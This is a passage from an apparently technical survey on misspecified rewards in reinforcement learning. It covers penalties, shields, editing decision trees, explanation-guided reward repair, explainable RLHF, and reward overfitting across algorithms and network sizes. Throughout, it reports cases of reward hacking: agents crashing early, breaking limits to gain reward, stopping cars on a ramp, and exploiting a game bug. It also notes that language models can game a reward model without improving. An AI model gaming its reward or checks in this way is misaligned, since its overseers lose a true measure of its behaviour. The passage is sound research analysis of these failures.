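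Doing nothing is the easiest way to avoid most penalties, since a stopped vehicle will not hit anything. A common defence is to penalise every step, but if a crash ends the episode, the agent may then do better by crashing early. In a small example from Nangue Tasse and colleagues, the agent loses 1 point per step, a safe exit is two steps away and an unsafe one is one step away. If the agent also loses only 1 point for entering the unsafe exit, the best policy is to head straight for it, since that ends the losses sooner. The penalty for the unsafe exit has to be more than 2 points before the agent walks to the safe one.

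### Editing the tree

When the surrogate tree is good enough to control the robot, engineers can edit the bad rule by hand instead of changing the reward. For the vehicle, they would relabel one leaf from "keep speed" to "brake" and use the tree instead of the network to drive.

In *XAI-N*, Roth, Liang and Manocha (2021) trained a network to drive a wheeled robot to a goal among obstacles and pedestrians. They turned the network into a decision tree with a variant of VIPER, then wrote programs to find and change the leaves responsible for particular faults. To fix freezing, for example, the program looks for leaves where the action is "stop" although the obstacles are not moving. It replaces the action with a left turn if most of the obstacles are on the right, and with a right turn otherwise.

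The network's main fault was that it swung from side to side on its way round obstacles, even though its reward included a term for smooth driving. The repair gave the leaves involved slower movements. In a simulated layout that the policies had not met in training, the results were:

| Policy | Runs with a crash | Runs with side-to-side swinging |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0% | 100% |
| Tree before editing | 67% | 95% |
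| Tree after editing 11 nodes | 4% | 6% |

Turning the network into a tree made the robot much more dangerous. The edit then removed most of the new crashes, presumably because the robot moved more slowly where it had been swinging. The final tree was smoother than the network, but it still crashed in 4% of runs and the network never crashed, so a designer who cared mainly about collisions would have kept the network.

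In a different tree, changing 30 of 621 nodes cut freezing from 28% of runs to none. A third repair, which changed 381 of 1,559 nodes, stopped a warehouse robot from getting in the way of a person it was following, but increased the robot's average path length from 9.45 to 17.3. So edits have side effects too, and the procedure doesn't weigh them against the benefit as training would.

*MSVIPER* (Roth, Liang and colleagues, 2022) improved the method by collecting data from several environments, which gave smaller trees. Changing 12 of 319 nodes reduced freezing from 100% of trials to 5%, and changing 11 of 1,429 nodes reduced swinging from 96% to 6%. On rough ground outdoors, editing a 17-node tree reduced vibration by about 9% and swinging by 17%. The large improvements come partly from the choice of trees, since not all of the original trees froze and the researchers needed ones that did.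 The tree for avoiding obstacles earned as much reward per step as the network, but the one for finding and following a person earned 0.19 against the network's 0.464.

Roth and colleagues intend their method for engineers who cannot retrain, perhaps because training is too expensive. It works only for robots with a fixed list of actions. An edit also leaves the reward unchanged, so the fault is likely to return when someone next trains a policy on that reward.

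### Constrained training

Some designers keep safety out of the reward and instead look for the policy with the highest reward among those that keep a separate measure of harm, such as the average number of collisions, below a limit. A common way to train such a policy is to multiply the measure by an adjustable weight and subtract the result from the reward. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, each agent's weight goes up when its collisions in an episode exceed the limit and comes down otherwise. The designer chooses an acceptable rate of collisions, which is often easier than choosing a penalty for each collision, and training finds the weight.

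For the vehicle, though, this approach has the same problem as before, because the adjustable weight is again a single collision penalty. Suppose the obstacle and the passage come up equally often, the reward contains only progress, and the designer allows collisions in 1% of these situations on average. The best policy within the limit takes the detour and keeps its speed near the obstacle, for 8 + 10 = 18 points of progress. Braking near the obstacle and using the passage would be safer but earns only 16. The best policy therefore satisfies the constraint while doing the opposite of what the designer wants in both places. A separate limit on collisions near obstacles would fix this, but, as with a local penalty, the designer has to know that it is needed.

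Researchers disagree about whether penalties or constraints are easier to use. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a constrained method, argues that fixed penalties often need large weights that differ from problem to problem and can make agents too cautious. Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue that a cost function can be as hard to write as a reward, and that agents trained under constraints often still break them. They report that their penalty did better than two constrained methods in simulated navigation. However, they had changed the task so that any collision ended the episode, which suits their method because it was designed for unsafe states that end an episode.

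Another way to impose a constraint is to scale down the agent's reward when it breaks a limit, as if the episode might have ended there. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes a trap in this. The scaling also shrinks any penalties in the reward. If a step earns 1 point for the task and loses 3 for using too much power, its total is −2. A violation severe enough to scale the reward to zero improves that to 0, so the robot gains by breaking the limit. The paper's solution is to make every reward term zero or positive, for example by rewarding low power use instead of penalising high use. (Multiplying a reward by a penalty factor carries a similar risk when the reward can be negative.)

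### Shields

A shield is a separate program that blocks unsafe actions, either during training or afterwards. Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build one as follows:

1. Write a model of the environment and a safety rule, such as "never collide".
2. For each action in each state, calculate the chance of breaking the rule within a set number of steps, assuming the safest possible actions afterwards.
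3. Allow the actions whose risk is at or below a chosen threshold, and block the rest.
4. If every action is above the threshold, allow only the safest one.

Their opening example resembles the vehicle's problem. An agent is at position 3 and an object is at position 7. The shield allows only braking because the distance is less than 5 metres. If the agent kept its speed, it would reach position 5, and from there even braking would end in a collision within two steps.

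A shield can make the vehicle use the passage, which a single collision cost cannot do. A risk threshold of 1.4% blocks keeping speed (2%) and swerving (1.5%) but allows the passage (1.25%), which the vehicle then uses because it earns more reward than the detour. This works because the shield compares only risks, whereas the reward trades risk against progress. It also depends on the passage being less risky than swerving. If the passage carried a risk of 1.75%, any threshold that allowed it would also allow swerving.

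Shields are usually large lookup tables, which are as hard to read as a neural network. Rieder and colleagues make them readable with a small tree that sorts states into groups by how dangerous they are, and a separate tree for each group that gives the allowed actions. For a simulated three-lane highway where the car can change its speed, the lookup table had 232,216 entries and a single tree for the whole shield had 555 nodes. The sorting tree had 57 nodes, and the group trees averaged about 45. They have not yet tested whether people understand these trees.

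The main drawback of a shield is that someone has to write a model of the environment with a finite number of states, and the calculated risks are only as accurate as that model. The shield also enforces only the rule it was built for, so one that prevents collisions would not stop the vehicle from frightening bystanders. The reward still favours keeping speed near obstacles, so the vehicle will continue to do so wherever the calculated risk is 1.3%.

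## Experiments that fed explanations back into the reward

A few research groups have described what a trained policy did wrong, changed the reward based on that description, and trained again. Delfosse and colleagues did this informally with their concept-based agents, and MacGlashan and colleagues changed the weight on a reward term after looking at decomposed values. Others have turned these steps into a set procedure and measured the results.

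A fall in bad behaviour does not by itself show that an explanation helped, because a designer might have chosen the same penalty without seeing one. A good experiment therefore compares designers who see explanations with designers who do not. It also tests the explanations with real people and checks for new faults, since a penalty can replace one bad behaviour with another.

### A tree that recognises bad actions

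An engineer can often tell that an action is bad without being able to write a rule that covers all such actions. Carmel and Katz (2023), in *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, propose a method in which the engineer only has to supply labels:

1. Record what the trained agent does, and label each pair of a state and an action as good or bad.
2. Fit a decision tree that predicts the label.
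3. Read the tree to find out what the bad pairs have in common, and correct it if necessary.
4. Train the agent again, and reduce its reward whenever the tree classifies its action as bad.
5. Try several sizes of reduction, and keep the agent that earns the most reward.

This tree, unlike a surrogate tree, takes the action as one of its inputs and predicts whether the engineer would call that action bad. It therefore does not describe the rest of the policy and cannot reveal a fault that nobody has labeled.

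The engineer also chooses which features the tree may test, such as the difference between two neighbouring sensor readings or the average of the last three, and this choice greatly affects how readable the tree is. For an agent that controls traffic lights, a tree with suitable features classified over 99% of pairs correctly (averaged over good and bad pairs) at a depth of 10. With features designed for a different task, the tree needed a depth of 20 to reach 98%, and Carmel and Katz found it harder to interpret.

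### Multiplying the reward

The engineer sets the size of the reduction with a number *m* between 0 and 1. When the tree classifies an action as bad, the training program multiplies a positive reward by *m* and divides a negative one by *m*, which lowers the reward in both cases. With *m* = 0.1, a reward of 10 becomes 1, and a reward of −1 becomes −10.

Take the vehicle again, and suppose that the engineer labels both keeping speed and swerving as bad near an obstacle. A vehicle that keeps its speed receives 10 points in 98% of cases and −90 when it crashes, for an average of 8. The multiplication changes the averages as follows:

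| *m* | Keep speed | Swerve | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | **8** | 7.5 | 6 |
| 0.9 | **6.8** | 6.5 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 5.6 | 5.4 | **6** |

The engineer doesn't need to know the gap between the actions in advance, but has to try several values of *m* and look at what each agent does. Choosing the agent with the highest original reward, as in step 5, would keep a vehicle that still drives fast past obstacles, because the agents trained with *m* = 1 and *m* = 0.9 earn 8 points under that reward and the one trained with *m* = 0.8 earns only 6. The rule is safe only if the original reward already gives good behaviour the highest score, in which case the reward is not misspecified.

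Multiplication also has no effect on a reward of zero. If the vehicle received its progress points only on arrival, a step near the obstacle would earn 0 unless the vehicle crashed, so multiplying that reward by 0.8 would change nothing. The crash penalty would rise from 100 to 125, which would lower the value of keeping speed from 8 to 7.5, still well above the value of braking. Subtracting a fixed penalty for every bad action would avoid this problem.

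Carmel and Katz call their choice of multiplication quite arbitrary and suggest potential-based shaping as one alternative. But that kind of shaping could not remove a behaviour that the reward really favours.

### Network traffic, traffic lights and Snake

Carmel and Katz tested the method on three agents. The first, Aurora, sets how fast a computer sends data over a network, and it sometimes lowered the rate even when conditions were nearly perfect. The second controls traffic lights, and it sometimes gave a green light to empty lanes while cars were waiting in others. The third plays Snake, a game where a snake grows by eating apples and dies if it hits a wall or its own body. This agent sometimes turned away from an apple even when no obstacle was nearby.

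| Agent | Fall in the share of bad actions | Reward earned | Extra training time | Depth of tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | about 60% | same or higher | up to 38% | 9 |
| Traffic lights | about 89.4% | higher | about 11% per episode | 10 |
| Snake | about 93% | about 1.5% lower | about 1% | 8 |

The researchers trained three to five agents for each value of *m*. Smaller values generally led to fewer bad actions. The traffic-light agents with the strongest penalties needed 30 to 40 more rounds of training before their performance settled.

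The gains in reward suggest that the original reward functions did not cause the bad actions in the first two cases. The penalty can only lower the score for any given behaviour, so agents that earned more must also have behaved better by the original standard. The first agents could therefore have earned more by avoiding the bad actions, but had failed to learn this. Carmel and Katz say much the same about the traffic lights, describing the bad actions as counterproductive to the agent's goals. The penalty worked as a training aid there. The experiment doesn't show how the method would perform if the original reward function favoured the bad behaviour.

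Snake could be different, because the average reward fell slightly. The agent's twelve inputs show obstacles only in the squares next to the snake's head, but a few of the "bad" turns might still have been worth making because they kept the snake clear of its own tail. The penalty may also have disrupted learning, or the difference may be due to chance, since there were only four agents per setting.

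An accurate tree can still cause many mistaken penalties once the bad behaviour becomes rare. Suppose a retrained agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are bad, and the tree classifies 99% of both good and bad actions correctly. It then flags 99 bad actions and 99 good ones, so half of the penalties are undeserved. The retrained agent may also reach states that were absent from the first agent's records, where the tree's accuracy is unknown.

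The tests do not show that the tree was necessary. For all three agents, the researchers labeled the pairs with a fixed criterion, such as whether the agent lowered its sending rate when ten successive readings were all below 1.2. They could have put that criterion directly into the reward, but they did not compare the two approaches. A fairer test would use labels from an engineer who can recognise bad actions but can't define them, which is the case the method was designed for.

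Aurora's tree classified an action as bad when it lowered the rate while several readings were below 1.195 and an average of three was below 1.2. This closely matches the rule behind the labels, which is reassuring. But only the researchers read the trees, and they already knew the rule. They planned a double-blind trial of labeling and reading the trees as future work.

Carmel and Katz also compared their agents with trees made by VIPER. In the traffic task, the VIPER tree took fewer bad actions than the network it imitated and earned more reward, perhaps because it smoothed over some of the network's mistakes. The retrained agent took even fewer bad actions than the VIPER tree. The researchers consider their own tree the better explanation, partly because it has 511 nodes and VIPER's has 3,139. However, their tree describes only one kind of mistake, while VIPER's covers everything the agent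 does at the crossroads.

They checked for side effects only through the total reward, which would miss a new fault that the reward also fails to penalise. For example, Aurora's tree classifies any increase in the sending rate as good, however small, so an agent could avoid the penalty by raising its rate slightly while still wasting most of the network's capacity.

### Users who explain what they dislike

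Explanations can also go from a person to the training process. Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, present a method called ITERS, in which a user marks bad behaviour and gives the reason for the mark:

1. Train the agent for 10,000 to 20,000 steps.
2. Show the user the 10 runs that score highest under the current reward.
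3. Let the user mark the start and end of any bad stretch, and explain the mark by picking out a feature of the state, picking out the actions, or writing a simple rule.
4. Make 10,000 variations on each marked stretch, which keep the part the user named and fill in the rest at random.
5. Train a network on these to predict how often the user has marked behaviour of this kind.
6. Use the prediction as a penalty, and return to step 1.

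The agent then trains on

reward = original reward − λ × predicted number of marks

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. (The paper's formula has a plus sign, but the text describes the term as a penalty.) The penalty grows if the user marks the same behaviour again in later rounds, so the user doesn't have to guess its size at the start.

High-scoring runs are a good place to look for faults in a reward function because they show the behaviour that earns the most reward. For the vehicle, these would be runs in which it passed obstacles at full speed without crashing. Crashes would be among the low-scoring runs, so the user would have to object to the near misses instead.

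The method relies heavily on the reason the user gives. Suppose the user marks a stretch in which the vehicle passes 2 metres from an obstacle at 9 metres per second, and names speed as the reason. The 10,000 variations will all have speeds of about 9 metres per second, but random distances to the obstacle. The network will learn to penalise that speed everywhere, including on an open road. A rule based on both speed and distance would avoid this, but the user has to know that both matter.

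Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS on three tasks, each with a cost missing from the reward:

| Task | Missing cost | What the user marks | Best λ | Average number of marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal on a 5 × 5 grid | Turning on the spot | Four turns in a row | 0.1 | 3 |
| Drive on a four-lane highway | Changing lanes | More than two lane changes in five steps | 2 | 123.33 |
| Keep a shop in stock | Deliveries | More than five orders in a week | 0.5 | 4.34 |

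The grid reward is badly wrong. It gives 1 point for reaching the goal and subtracts 1 for every step forward, but it doesn't penalize turning. An agent that starts four steps from the goal therefore spins until time runs out, which scores 0, instead of going to the goal, which scores −3. More training would not help, so the grid is a better test of reward repair than the tasks Carmel and Katz used.

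With a suitable λ, ITERS repaired all three behaviours. On the grid and in the shop, the agents did about as well as agents trained on the complete reward. On the highway, they changed lanes about as rarely as agents trained on the complete reward. These results are averages over three training runs with different random seeds.

The right penalty strength, λ, varied between tasks. In the shop, values from 0.1 to 0.5 all worked within 30 rounds, while 0.01 helped but was too weak. On the highway, a λ of 2 reduced the lane changes within 50 rounds, but 0.5 and 1 did not. On the grid, 0.1 worked faster than 0.2. Gajcin and colleagues suspect that the stronger penalty also penalized good actions. They found these values by hand, and could compare each agent with one trained on the complete reward. A designer with a real task has no such agent and would have to judge each λ by watching the results.

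The highway needed far more marks because there are many different ways to change lanes too often and the positions and speeds are continuous. The average of 123 marks doesn't include the work of finding the stretches to mark, which requires someone to watch 10 runs in each of 50 rounds, or 500 runs in total.

In the experiments, a program played the user. It marked stretches of behaviour according to a fixed rule and always gave the right reason, whereas real users get tired, overlook things and change their minds. The researchers mention a user study as future work. They did not run a version in which the user marks stretches without explaining them, so it's unclear how many marks the explanations saved.

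The grid and shop experiments are better than the highway one at detecting new faults. In those two tasks, the researchers scored the agents with the complete reward, which would reflect any new habit that lost points. For the highway, they plotted only the number of lane changes, because the differently trained agents had nearly the same overall scores. That plot would not show whether a car that stayed in its lane was following others too closely.

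### A warehouse robot

Iucci's 2021 master's thesis, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Risk Mitigation in Human-Robot Collaboration Scenarios*, written with the telecommunications company Ericsson, is closer to ordinary engineering. A simulated robot drives around a warehouse it shares with people. Its navigation software plans the route, and a trained policy multiplies the robot's speed by one of twelve factors, from 0 (stop) to 1.4. An earlier version of the policy was so cautious that it slowed the robot nearly all the time.

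Iucci applied reward decomposition with five terms: distance to obstacles, speed, progress towards the goal, direction of turning, and collisions. For an overview of the policy, he used a method by Hayes and Shah that answers questions in plain English. It works in three steps:

1. Sort the robot's states into nine groups, according to whether it is slow, medium or fast and whether the nearest obstacle is in a critical, warning or safe zone.
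2. Find the action that the policy chose most often in each group.
3. Merge groups that have the same action, and write each result as a sentence.

According to the resulting summary, the robot stops if an obstacle is in the critical zone and slows down if one is in the warning zone. If the nearest obstacle is in the safe zone, the robot speeds up, unless it is already slow, in which case it keeps the same speed. This exception is odd, because a slow robot with nothing near it should speed up. Iucci concluded that the reward should be changed for this situation, perhaps by adding a penalty, but he does not report trying any change.

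The counts behind the summary make that diagnosis doubtful:

| Obstacle zone | Robot's speed | Stop | Slow down | Keep speed | Speed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Slow | 5.9% | 30.3% | **32.7%** | 31.1% |
| Critical | Fast | **47.4%** | 22.7% | 15.3% | 14.6% |

When the robot was slow and in the clear, it chose to keep its speed only slightly more often than to speed up. Judging by the totals in the thesis, "keep speed" covers four of the twelve factors and "speed up" covers three, so a robot that chose at random would also keep its speed more often (33% against 25%). Per factor, the robot chose to speed up more often. The odd sentence may come from how the summary groups the actions, in which case a penalty would target a preference that the robot doesn't have.

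More seriously, the robot stops whenever an obstacle is in the critical zone, according to the summary, but when it was moving fast, it stopped there less than half the time and sped up about 15% of the time. Some of these actions may date from early in training, since Iucci collected the data while the robot was still learning. Even so, a safety engineer would want to know about the 15%, which is missing from the summary just as exceptions within a leaf are missing from the leaf's label.

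Iucci ran the same analysis on a policy trained for only 1,000 steps. The policy's most common action at high speed near an obstacle was to speed up, the most dangerous option. The cause here was too little training, so a designer who added a penalty at that stage would have addressed the wrong problem.

Reward decomposition gave a similar result for one decision of the main policy. The robot was moving fast and turning towards an obstacle in the warning zone, and the policy chose a factor of 0.9. The reward function scored a factor of 0.4 highest, so it ranked slowing down above the policy's choice, as a designer would want. The fully trained policy picked the highest-scoring factor 44% of the time, compared with 16% for an undertrained policy and about 8% expected from random choice.

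The final policy used a much wider range of speeds than the overcautious one. Iucci credits the two kinds of explanation with an important role in refining the reward over several rounds of tuning, but he also made other changes. He had the policy scale the speed of both wheels by a single factor instead of scaling each separately. He also kept the three zones at a constant size. Previously they had shrunk whenever the robot slowed down, so obstacles rarely counted as close and the robot got little practice with dangerous situations. Finally, he switched the policy off when no obstacle was near.

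Any of these changes could have made the robot less timid, and the thesis includes no experiment that changed only the reward. It also doesn't compare using explanations with tuning by ordinary inspection, and only its author used the explanations. The thesis is a useful record of an engineer using explanations to look for faults, but it leaves how to fix a fault once it is found to future research.

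### Automatic repair from critical moments

Some researchers have automated the repair, mostly by changing how the agent trains. Cheng and colleagues describe a method called EDGE that finds the decisive moments in games an agent lost and tries random actions there. If an action turns the loss into a win, the method stores it in a table, which the agent uses whenever it meets the same state again. The results depend on how many random actions the designer can try and how large a table the agent can use.

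A related approach restarts training from the critical moments to give the agent more practice at them. Cheng and colleagues say this can easily lead to overfitting, where the agent does well in those moments but worse in others. A later version mixes critical moments with ordinary starting points to prevent this. Mixing starting points would also make sense for the heavier vehicle that needed extra practice near obstacles.

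Liu and Zhu's method, also in the survey, feeds explanations into the reward. It identifies the agent's mistakes, then solves jointly for a way to shape the reward using the explanations and for the best policy under the shaped reward and certain constraints. It outperformed existing methods on simulated robots. But all of these methods need a measure of success, and if that measure is the suspect reward, they will make the agent better at exploiting it.

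ICoPro, another method in the survey, depends less on the reward. People watch the agent and supply a better action where it goes wrong. Training then raises the Q-value of that action above those of the alternatives, while the agent continues to learn from the imperfect reward. In Atari games and driving tasks, this brought the agent's behaviour closer to people's preferences even when some of their corrections were wrong. The method doesn't fix the reward, so a new agent would need the corrections again.

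### Tracing a bad answer to its training data

A language model's reward model is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, so when the language model gives a bad answer that the reward model scores highly, there is no formula to correct. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead search the training data for the choices that led to the bad answer and try to undo their effect.

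The search uses the last layer of the reward model, which takes a list of numbers, or features, for each prompt and answer and calculates the score as a weighted sum of them. For every choice in the training data, one can subtract the features of the rejected answer from those of the preferred one. Training raises the scores of these differences. If a bad answer's features equal a weighted average of several differences, its score is the same weighted average of their scores. For example, if its features are 60% of a difference scoring 5 plus 40% of one scoring 2.5, the answer scores 4. The explanation for the bad answer is then the two choices that produced those differences.

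The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Collect the language model's answers to 500 prompts, score them with a separate reward model, and flag those below a threshold set with the help of human ratings.
2. For each flagged answer, add the nearest choices from the training data one by one until some weighted average of them matches the answer's features. (If no exact match is possible, use the closest point that the training data can produce.)
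3. Reverse the training of the original reward model on those choices, so that it becomes less likely to agree with them.
4. Train the language model on the flagged prompts with the altered reward model, and penalise it for changing its answers to the other prompts.

Deleting the choices and starting again would be simpler but take far more resources, and a choice that misleads the model on one prompt may be useful for others. If the reversed training in step 3 goes on for too long, the reward model will move past indifference and learn to prefer the answer that people rejected.

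The search also doesn't show that the choices it finds caused the bad answer's high score. They resemble the answer in the reward model's features, but the answer might have scored just as highly without them. Influence functions address this more directly by estimating what would change if a training example were missing, but Cheng and colleagues cite several studies in which influence functions worked poorly for language models, possibly because changes in a model's parameters don't reliably predict changes in its behaviour.

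Liu and colleagues tested the procedure on dialogue and summarisation, using small language models (1.3 to 7 billion parameters) that they had already trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and ReMax. On new prompts, the PPO models beat their versions from before reinforcement learning in 64% to 70% of comparisons, and the repaired models did so in 73% to 79%. The results for ReMax were similar.

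They also compared the repaired PPO models directly with the unrepaired ones on the 500 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model and task | Wins on flagged prompts | Wins on all 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B, dialogue | 79.1% | 70.8% |
| Pythia 2.8B, dialogue | 76.4% | 71.9% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 75.8% | 69.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, summaries | 80.4% | 74.1% |

GPT-4's judgments matter because the only other judge was the reward model that had flagged the bad answers. A language model could learn to score well on that reward model without improving. GPT-4 was not used to flag answers, and its judgments mostly agreed with the reward model's.

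The win rates are lower over all 500 prompts than over the flagged ones. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the repair may have made some good answers slightly worse. It's hard to tell from these figures, because the overall rate would also be lower if the good answers had stayed the same. A separate count for the good answers would show whether they got worse, and would test for new faults more directly than an overall win rate.

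The researchers treat the improvement on flagged prompts as evidence that their explanations are correct. But unlike the unrepaired models, the repaired models had an extra round of training aimed at the prompts where they had done badly. Some of the improvement could come from that extra round, regardless of which choices the reward model unlearned. Reversing the training on the same number of randomly chosen examples would separate the two effects, as the comparison with ordinary preference data did for He and colleagues.

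## How hand-tuned rewards overfit to the tests used to tune them

Designers usually check a repaired reward by retraining the same algorithm and watching the result in the scenes that showed the fault. Suppose the vehicle's designer tests it only on a road with an obstacle. They raise the collision penalty from 100 until the vehicle reliably brakes, and settle on 250, so the reward passes the test it was tuned on. On the next route, the designer wants the vehicle to use the narrow passage, but the higher penalty makes it take the detour.

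This is reward overfitting. Booth and colleagues define it in terms of learning contexts, each of which combines an algorithm, its settings and an environment. Let *D*₁ be the contexts the designer tested, *D* the wider range in which people will use the reward, and *F*, as before, the designer's own measure of a policy. A reward *R*₁ is overfit to *D*₁ if there is another reward *R*₂ such that

average *F* in *D*₁: *R*₁ beats *R*₂

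average *F* in *D*: *R*₂ beats *R*₁

In the example, *R*₁ could be the reward with a collision penalty of 250 and *R*₂ the reward with the original penalty of 100. *R*₁ does better on the test road, but *R*₂ does better overall if passages are common and obstacles are rare.

A policy can overfit too, and that needs a different remedy. Suppose every obstacle in training stood on the left, and the vehicle learned to brake only for those. It will drive fast past obstacles on the right, even though braking would earn more under the same reward. The Pong agent that watched its opponent had the same kind of fault. A designer can tell which problem they have by training a new policy in the new scenes with the reward unchanged. If the new policy behaves well, the old one had overfitted, but if it still takes the detour after successful training, the problem is in the reward.

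Changing the algorithm complicates this test, because a reward may rank the right behaviour first and still work only with the algorithm its designer used, perhaps because its values are too large for another algorithm to learn from stably. The definition also covers this case, since it depends only on the behaviour that training produces.

### Eight checks on published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues studied ten of their 19 driving publications closely, mostly by writing to the authors. They developed eight checks for a reward function, most of which need no training:

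| Sign of trouble | What they found |
|---|---|
| The reward pays for a way of driving instead of an outcome, without a safeguard | 13 of 19 publications clearly paid for ways of driving, and 2 more arguably did |
| It ranks two drives differently from people | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash above staying parked |
| It accepts too much risk | All 9 (one from a racing game) |
| Trained policies exploit a loophole | No blatant cases |
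| An outcome that matters is missing | No count |
| Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| The designers tuned the reward by trial and error | All 8 teams that described their process |
| The publication omits part of the problem, such as the discount rate | 9 of 10 publications |

Failing any of the first four checks means the reward has a problem, while failing the others is only a warning. One reward, for example, penalised changing lanes, which usually encourages steady driving but also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Eight of the ten closely studied publications used shaping terms like this. None separated these terms from the true objective or discussed whether they changed the best policy.

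A reward function with no blatant loopholes can still be faulty. Knox and colleagues suggest that designers would have noticed and removed any such loophole while tuning the reward by trial and error. But this tuning removes only the faults that show up in the tested policies. It can easily leave a reward that scores a crash above staying parked, because that fault matters mainly when a sensible driver would refuse to set off, as in very bad weather.

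They also suspect that designers often train their final agent for longer than the agents they used for tuning. In that case, nobody has tested the reward under the conditions in which it is used. Comparisons between algorithms are also less reliable, because the reward suits the algorithm the designers used to tune it.

Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two situations. A designer may tune a shaping reward defined separately from the true reward, because shaping is part of the method for solving the problem and doesn't change the problem. A designer may also revise the true reward if watching the agent has changed their understanding of what they want, but only to match that new understanding.

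A designer who reads a surrogate tree can use the second exception. If an odd branch in the vehicle's tree makes the designer realise that fast driving frightens bystanders, adding a term for frightened bystanders is a legitimate correction. Raising the collision penalty until this vehicle brakes is legitimate only if the designer thinks a crash is that bad.

### Rewards that work for one learner

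Of the 24 practitioners Booth and colleagues surveyed, 13 had changed their latest reward because learning had stalled, and 7 because the agent had found a loophole. Eleven had changed the algorithm or its settings when learning stalled. Practitioners therefore often adjust the reward and the learner to suit each other.

To measure the effect, Booth and colleagues used Hungry Thirsty, the grid world with food and water from their study of experts. They chose each of a reward's four numbers from nine values between −1 and 1 and left out rewards that obviously fail, which gave 5,196 rewards. They trained ten agents on each reward under each setting, using Q-learning, a simple algorithm that stores its Q-values in a table. They scored each reward by the total number of steps its agents spent without hunger over all of training.

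They varied the discount rate and the learning rate, which controls how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates. They also compared Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks (PPO, A2C and DDQN) on 107 rewards that experts wrote by hand. For each pair of contexts, they ranked the rewards by score and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

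| Change of context | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Discount rate 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount rate 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount rate 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |
| PPO to A2C | 0.25 |
| PPO to Q-learning | 0.13 |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | −0.08 to −0.01 |

A reward's rank with one learning algorithm barely predicted its rank with another. One handwritten reward gave −0.1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.2 for being only hungry, 0.5 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Agents trained on it with DDQN averaged 232,055 steps without hunger, while those trained with A2C averaged 107. Another 30 runs with each algorithm confirmed the difference.

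The correlations probably overstate the problem somewhat. An average over ten agents is noisy, and noise alone pushes a correlation towards zero. The discount rate is also partly a choice about the task, because it can change which policy is optimal, so changing it may have made some rewards wrong, not just harder to learn from. However, the researchers retrained 1,000 times with the rewards that differed most between settings, and those differences remained.

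For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the simplest, which gives 1 point for every step without hunger and nothing otherwise. This is exactly what the researchers wanted the agent to maximise.

The 30 experts in the observation study each had about an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and 97% used shaping even though all the available algorithms could learn from the plain reward. Booth and colleagues later retrained agents on each participant's rewards with standard versions of PPO, A2C and DDQN. They counted a participant as having overfitted if one of the participant's abandoned rewards beat the submitted one by more than 20,000 steps with at least one of these algorithms.

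By this criterion, 15 of 22 participants (68%) had overfitted. The others had tried only one reward or had submitted one that failed even in the easiest layouts. One participant had abandoned a reward that achieved 138,092 steps with DDQN in favour of one that achieved 1,031. The submitted reward used numbers up to 100, compared with a maximum of 1 in the abandoned one, and this difference may have disrupted DDQN's learning.

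The criterion is looser than the formal definition. The researchers did not check that the submitted reward did better with the participant's own algorithm and settings, so some of the 15 may have chosen badly. The result still shows that experts often discard a reward that would have worked better for someone else.

The study also has a clearer example of overfitting to scenes. Food and water moved to new random corners each time a participant trained an agent. Of the submitted rewards, 83% had a correct optimal policy when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. A participant who trained four agents, all on easy layouts, could have seen nothing wrong.

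Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one that states the task and one that helps the agent learn it. Others can then judge any algorithm by the first and replace the second. This works well in Hungry Thirsty, where one line states the task, but helps less in driving, where nobody has a formula for the first reward function.

### Learners strong enough to exploit the reward

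A faulty reward can also pass its tests because the learner is too weak to exploit it. Pan and colleagues showed this in 2022 with the cars that stopped on the ramp, which did so only once their network was large enough. They varied their networks' parameter counts by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. For four of their nine flawed rewards, behaviour changed suddenly at some network size, and the flawed reward rose sharply as the true reward fell.

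Other ways of strengthening the learner had similar effects. In the Atari game Riverraid, agents trained on a reward that penalised jerky movement too lightly earned more true reward at first, then less as training went on. This supports the worry about designers who tune with short runs and finish with a long one. In the traffic task, giving the agent finer control over acceleration left the flawed reward about the same but lowered the true reward.

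Stronger agents did not always score worse in the ordinary game. With a different Riverraid reward, which rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks steered better, survived longer and so scored more points in the ordinary game. However, a few agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.

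Designers save time by tuning a reward with small networks, but the reward may then fail when they use it to train a large one. Some of the changes were sudden, so steady improvement across small networks doesn't guarantee improvement at the next size up. The later experiments in Hungry Thirsty show that a reward can also fail when the designer switches to a different algorithm, even one that isn't obviously stronger.

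Pan and colleagues proposed comparing each new policy with a trusted one of moderate ability and flagging those that behave very differently. An engineer could do something similar by fitting surrogate trees to a small and a large network and reading the branches where the trees disagree. But a large difference may be an improvement, so someone still has to judge it.

### Judging a reward before training

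A designer can avoid dependence on a particular learner by testing the reward itself. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for this called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is the record of one run, from its first state to its last. The designer calculates the coefficient as follows:

1. Collect a varied set of trajectories.
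2. Ask a person which trajectory in each pair is better.
3. Calculate the return of each trajectory under the proposed reward.
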